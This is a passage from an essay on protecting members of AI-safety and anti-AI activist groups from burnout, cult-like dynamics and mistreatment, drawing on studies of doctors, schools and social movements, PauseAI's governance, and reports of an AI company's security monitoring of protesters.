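Brennan's main advice on autonomy is to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to have several friends outside the community. Similarly, the American Psychological Association's ethics code bars psychologists from taking on a second role in a client's life, such as employer, if it could cloud their judgement or lead to exploitation. This rule is based on long experience of harm, not on trials. It would have prohibited most of what Leverage's trainers did.

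Separating housing from work can be expensive. An organiser on a small stipend may only be able to afford San Francisco by sharing a house with colleagues. As a cheaper compromise, the residents could hold the lease themselves and agree that anyone who quits the group can stay for three months.

Limited terms could also help. A volunteer whose role ends after six months unless they renew it can leave without announcing that they are giving up on the cause. Defaults can matter a great deal. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that 86% of new employees at an American company joined its pension plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 49% when they had to ask. Nobody seems to have tested whether defaults work as well on activists, who care much more about their campaign than most people do about enrolling in a pension. With limited terms, a group would also lose some experienced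 people it would like to keep.

A 2019 study by Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev of more than 800 American companies over three decades found that the number of women managers tended to fall after companies introduced formal grievance procedures for sexual harassment. This is probably because people who complain often suffer retaliation and then leave. A written procedure is therefore not enough. The person who hears complaints needs to be someone the leaders can't dismiss, and a group should check what has happened to each complainant six months later. Two small organisations could hear each other's complaints at almost no cost, but the AI safety field is so small that the person hearing a complaint may well be a friend of the accused.

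Staying in touch with people who leave takes even less effort. It makes leaving easier for current members, because they can see that former members keep their friends. It is not always right, since someone who left after mistreating a colleague should not be able to keep contacting that person.

Brennan and Habryka partly disagree about whom to let in. Habryka would somewhat avoid attracting people who have few other options, because leaving is hardest for them. Brennan advises such people to be cautious about joining high-demand groups, but also asks the community to consider giving struggling newcomers more support. Habryka's approach would protect some people from groups like Leverage, but it might also have excluded Mike Blume, who arrived at Benton House depressed and out of work and did well there. A compromise could be to welcome people in precarious positions as volunteers but not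 let them depend on the group for a home or an income.

Both also warn against relying on a single group for one's whole social life. Habryka adds that groups should avoid a sharp line between insiders and outsiders, so that a member who does a little less loses a little standing instead of all of it. He would also limit secrecy, so that members can get an outside opinion on their decisions.

### What reduces burnout

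Most of the good evidence on burnout comes from studies of doctors. In 2017 Maria Panagioti and colleagues combined 19 controlled studies of programmes to reduce burnout, covering about 1,550 doctors. On average the programmes reduced burnout slightly. Changes to the work itself, such as lighter schedules, had more effect (0.45 standard deviations) than teaching individual doctors to cope (0.18). For a campaign whose organisers work 62 hours a week, reducing those hours would probably help more than offering a meditation class.

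The main change a campaign can make is to divide the work into smaller jobs. Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI gives volunteers "clearly bounded work", and its British branch has built a platform where people claim defined tasks that suit their skills and free time. The German national chapter tries to make sure that a local group would survive its leader's departure. This is meant to keep the movement growing, but it should also make it easier for a tired leader to stop.

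Suppose two organisers each work 60 hours a week. Twenty volunteers could do the same work at 6 hours each. If each volunteer also spends an hour and a half a week on handovers and meetings, that adds 30 hours in total, but nobody has to work more than one day a week. Some jobs, such as negotiating with a minister, are also hard to split between twenty people.

Jessica de Bloom and colleagues concluded in a 2009 review that holidays slightly improve health and wellbeing, but that the benefit disappears within two to four weeks of going back to work. A week off after a big campaign won't make up for months of overwork, so regular days off are probably better.

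Peer support has had mixed results. In a randomised trial published in 2014, Colin West and colleagues studied 74 doctors at the Mayo Clinic. Half met in small facilitated groups for a paid hour every other week over nine months. They became more engaged and less detached from their patients than the others, but their stress and symptoms of depression did not improve noticeably more. Talking can also do harm. A 2002 review by Suzanna Rose and colleagues found that single-session counselling soon after a trauma did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder, and in one trial people who had received it were more likely to have the disorder a year later. Activists should therefore be offered the chance to talk to someone after a frightening arrest, but it should be voluntary.

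Groups like those Brennan studied face a further danger, because emotional conversations were much of the problem there. Brennan considers it a warning sign if people spend most of their time together discussing psychology and social dynamics. The sign is more serious if the conversations last for many hours and displace other activities, dwell on members' feelings about each other, or are tense and no fun. A one-hour discussion every other week, led by someone with no power over the participants, is much safer.

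Nobody seems to have tested these safeguards with activists in a controlled trial. Paul Gorski interviewed 14 education activists who said mindfulness had eased their burnout, but his study didn't include people who had tried it and given up.

Some strain comes from what people expect of themselves. Brennan asks the community to be realistic about how few people will get jobs in AI safety, and not to treat the rest as if their lives were pointless. Habryka suggests that ambitious people spend some time calmly contemplating failure, because desperation to succeed can drive them to extremes. A movement that follows this advice might lose some of its most driven recruits, though they may also be the most likely to burn out.

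### PauseAI's rules

Da Rui and Fournes give the most detailed public account of how any of these groups governs itself. In its first years, PauseAI had about twenty leaders, and a different subset attended each meeting. Since December 2025, it has had a small paid executive team that reports to a board, and a council through which chapter leaders and senior volunteers can give advice. PauseAI has also added a federation charter to the common documents and the revocable licence to use its name. Chapters pass important press requests to the central organisation, which is taking ownership of the web domains and social media accounts they rely on.

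Da Rui and Fournes list five ways the movement could fail. The table shortens their wording.

| What could go wrong | Early sign | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| People think a pause would let China win | Others quote PauseAI's material to justify racing | Ask for a binding treaty, never a pause by one side |
| PauseAI looks hostile to technology | Press coverage calls it Luddite | A positive message, and distance from general anti-AI feeling |
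| Chapters drift from the mission, or someone captures them | Chapters' messages depart from the core values | Charter, code of conduct and revocable licence |
| The public links PauseAI with violence | Someone near the movement advocates or uses violence | Strict nonviolence, and public dissociation from anyone who breaks it |
| PauseAI takes money that would do more good elsewhere | Hard to observe directly | Varied funding, outside advice and willingness to shrink or merge |

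None of the five failure modes is harm to members. Even the entry on violence is about losing legitimacy, not people getting hurt. Da Rui and Fournes plan to publish more about failure modes, and they were writing for donors, who mainly wanted to know whether the strategy would work. But the rest of the post sets no limit on hours and includes no procedure for complaints about leaders or plan for people who leave. They describe the code of conduct as making clear who counts as a member, and there seems to be no public companion document on members' welfare. Individual chapters may have their own rules.

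A sixth row, for harm to members, would be easy to write. The early sign could be an organiser who has gone three months without a week off, or a run of people who leave and never speak to their old colleagues again. The safeguard could be a named person outside the leadership with the power to investigate. Da Rui and Fournes also rate how reversible each failure is, and harm to members would have to be rated only partly reversible, because an apology can't undo two lost years or an abandoned degree.

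PauseAI's nonviolence rule is the strongest of its safeguards, and da Rui and Fournes want chapters to keep making the ethical and practical case for it so that members come to believe in it themselves. Brennan similarly suggests that the rationalist community talk about ethical injunctions of the kind Yudkowsky described. It is hard to test whether such rules prevent violence, since almost nobody in these groups is violent, but they do give other members a clear reason to object early.

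### Control from the centre and hidden power

A central office that can take away a chapter's name and accounts can quickly stop a chapter that starts praising arson, but it can also use that power against a chapter that criticises it. A public complaint about overwork, for example, could look like a departure from the message. One way to limit this is to let the central office suspend a chapter immediately for promoting violence, but require written reasons and an independent appeal for anything else. That would slow PauseAI's response when a chapter's offence is embarrassing but not dangerous.

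Doing without leaders doesn't solve the problem. Many women's liberation groups had rejected leaders and formal rules when Jo Freeman, an American feminist and political scientist, gave the 1970 talk that became *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*. Freeman argued that every group has some structure. In these groups, power went to circles of friends who talked between meetings, and newcomers couldn't work out how the group made decisions. Members couldn't remove these women because they had never elected them. Journalists who wanted someone to quote chose spokeswomen themselves, and other members came to resent those women.

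Freeman recommended that groups give specific people authority over specific tasks, hold them accountable to the whole group, spread information widely and share access to equipment and skills. She also wanted jobs to rotate, because people who keep a job too long come to treat it as their property, but slowly enough that each person has time to learn the job well.

Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* that small groups of friends suit people better, and that formal structures copy the institutions activists are trying to change. Levine and Freeman both wrote mainly from experience and didn't measure how members fared. Freeman's argument fits Leverage well, where some trainers had great power that nobody had clearly given them. By the same argument, PauseAI's members seem better off now that a named team and a board have replaced a shifting group of twenty leaders, because they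 at least know who is responsible. PauseAI's new rule that decisions count only if they are written down should help too. The weakness is that volunteers can advise the executives but, as far as the post shows, can't vote them out. Stop AI's members can elect their leader, though this means someone has to lose, as Kirchner did.

### Expelling someone

Expulsion separates a dangerous person from people they might hurt, but it can also cut them off from everyone who might calm them down. In Swedish experiments published in 2020, Emma Renström, Hanna Bäck and Holly Knapton found that people who were especially sensitive to rejection became more willing to join in with a radical group after being excluded. The exclusion was brief and artificial, so losing a whole circle of friends would probably have a stronger effect.

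Never expelling anyone can also cause harm. Brennan reports that Leverage disliked firing people and moved them between teams instead. As a result, it kept some members who were being harmed by its psychological methods and others who were harming their colleagues.

American schools have tested a more careful approach called threat assessment, in which a trained team works out whether a student who has made a threat means it, and why they made it. In a trial published in 2012, Dewey Cornell and colleagues randomly assigned 40 schools to start using threat assessment at once or to wait a year. Of the 201 students who made threats, those in the schools using it were about four times as likely to receive counselling and about a third as likely to receive a long suspension. The trial was too small to show whether this prevented violence, and a volunteer group has no school psychologist. But a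 group could still take away a threatening member's role and access to money, while someone other than the victim stays in touch with them and knows when to call the police.

### Families and funders

Brennan advises relatives who think a group is harming someone to keep up the relationship, have normal conversations, and avoid attacking the group or making the person defend it. Research on alcohol gives this some support. In 1999 William Miller, Robert Meyers and Scott Tonigan published a trial with 130 people who were worried about a relative's drinking. Some learned to stay on good terms with the drinker and to reward sober behaviour, and 64% of them got the drinker into treatment. Others prepared for a family confrontation, but most never went through with it, which partly explains why only 30% of them succeeded. Among those who learned to detach themselves and look after their own lives,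 13% got the drinker into treatment.

The trial suggests that a worried parent will have more influence by inviting a daughter to dinner than by sending her a cult checklist. The drawback is that the parent may have to listen to a lot about AI and say little. Joining a campaign is not an illness, and the trial doesn't show that families should try to get anyone to leave one.

Funders' decisions affect members' health as well as a group's strategy. Da Rui and Fournes call movement-building badly neglected and say PauseAI needs $300,000 a year to survive. Funders may have good reasons to refuse, such as doubts about whether protest works, concern for their reputation, or US legal limits on funding lobbying. But when they refuse, the work often falls to people like Fournes, who did it unpaid for two years. A group that could close if it lost one grant is also unlikely to hire someone to hear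 complaints.

More money alone would not solve this. With about $1 million a year, PauseAI would hire directors of operations, policy and fundraising and two regional organisers. With $3.5 million, it would add organisers, lobbyists, a content team and a chief of staff to keep the organisation from breaking down as it grew. None of these jobs is mainly about looking after members. In return for a grant, a funder could ask for a job that is, along with time off and an outside complaints contact.

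Such conditions give donors power over a movement. J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert argued in 1986 that foundations had steered the American civil rights movement towards professional organisations and away from grassroots protest. Conditions about how a group treats people are therefore safer than conditions about what it says. A group may also hide its problems from a funder who could close it down, so someone other than the funder should hear complaints.

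### Police and companies

Police can calm a protest or inflame it. Clifford Stott and colleagues observed how two Portuguese police forces handled England football fans at Euro 2004. One force had officers in ordinary uniform mix with the fans and act only against individuals who caused trouble. The other treated the whole crowd as a threat, and the only serious riots involving England fans happened in an area it policed. That area was a beach resort full of people drinking, so policing was not the only difference. Undercover policing can also damage groups. For more than forty years, undercover officers spied on British campaign groups, and some had long relationships with women who did not know they were police. Activists who know this history have reason to be wary of newcomers, but that wariness tends to isolate a group.

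AI companies now watch activists too. In *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (The American Prospect, 9 September 2026), Daniel Boguslaw reported that Anthropic had advertised in August for an intelligence analyst to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats, which included activism alongside terrorism and crime. He also found a 2025 podcast in which an Anthropic security manager described getting about an hour's warning from Samdesk, a monitoring company, that a protest would start early. Anthropic changed an executive's route and brought them in through a hotel's service entrance. Another security manager said the aim was "proactive and predictive and preventative" work.

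Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. It had told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. According to the newspaper, Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to police.

The evidence shows that Anthropic followed the timing of a lawful protest, tracks some individuals and lists activism as a possible threat. Some headlines went further. "Pre-crime" in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) comes from the report on Anthropic, not from the company. Tech Times UK ran a similar headline, *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026), but the article says there is no evidence that Anthropic can predict who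 will commit a crime, that it investigated individuals at the protest or that it used its AI, Claude, to watch them.

The company has reasons to be careful. Five days after the attack on Sam Altman's home, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed", according to the Wall Street Journal's *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives*. The incident ended without violence.

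But caution can hurt people who are no danger. Anthropic told San Francisco police about a user who had written to Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights". According to Boguslaw, the company then refused to show the police his messages, citing its own policy, so they could not judge for themselves how serious he was. The man said he had been joking, and the police neither arrested nor charged him. Eric Goldman, a Santa Clara University law professor quoted by Common Dreams, has some sympathy for the companies, which could be liable if they keep quiet and someone then commits a crime. He also thinks that as the companies become more hated, they will face pressure to report people the police shouldn't be targeting.

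There seems to be no research on how company monitoring affects AI campaigners. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the public learned about mass surveillance by the US government, so people may avoid even lawful activity if they think someone is watching. Monitoring could drive away a chapter's cautious members first, leaving those who mind it least. It also gives a controlling leader real evidence for the claim that the group has outside enemies.

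A company could reduce these drawbacks by publishing its criteria for tracking someone, keeping records of threats separate from records of protests, and deleting the names of people who turn out to be harmless. This would also be in the company's own interest. Stop AI's own members warned the AI companies when they feared what Kirchner might do, and activists will be slower to give such warnings if they expect a company to use what they say against peaceful protesters.
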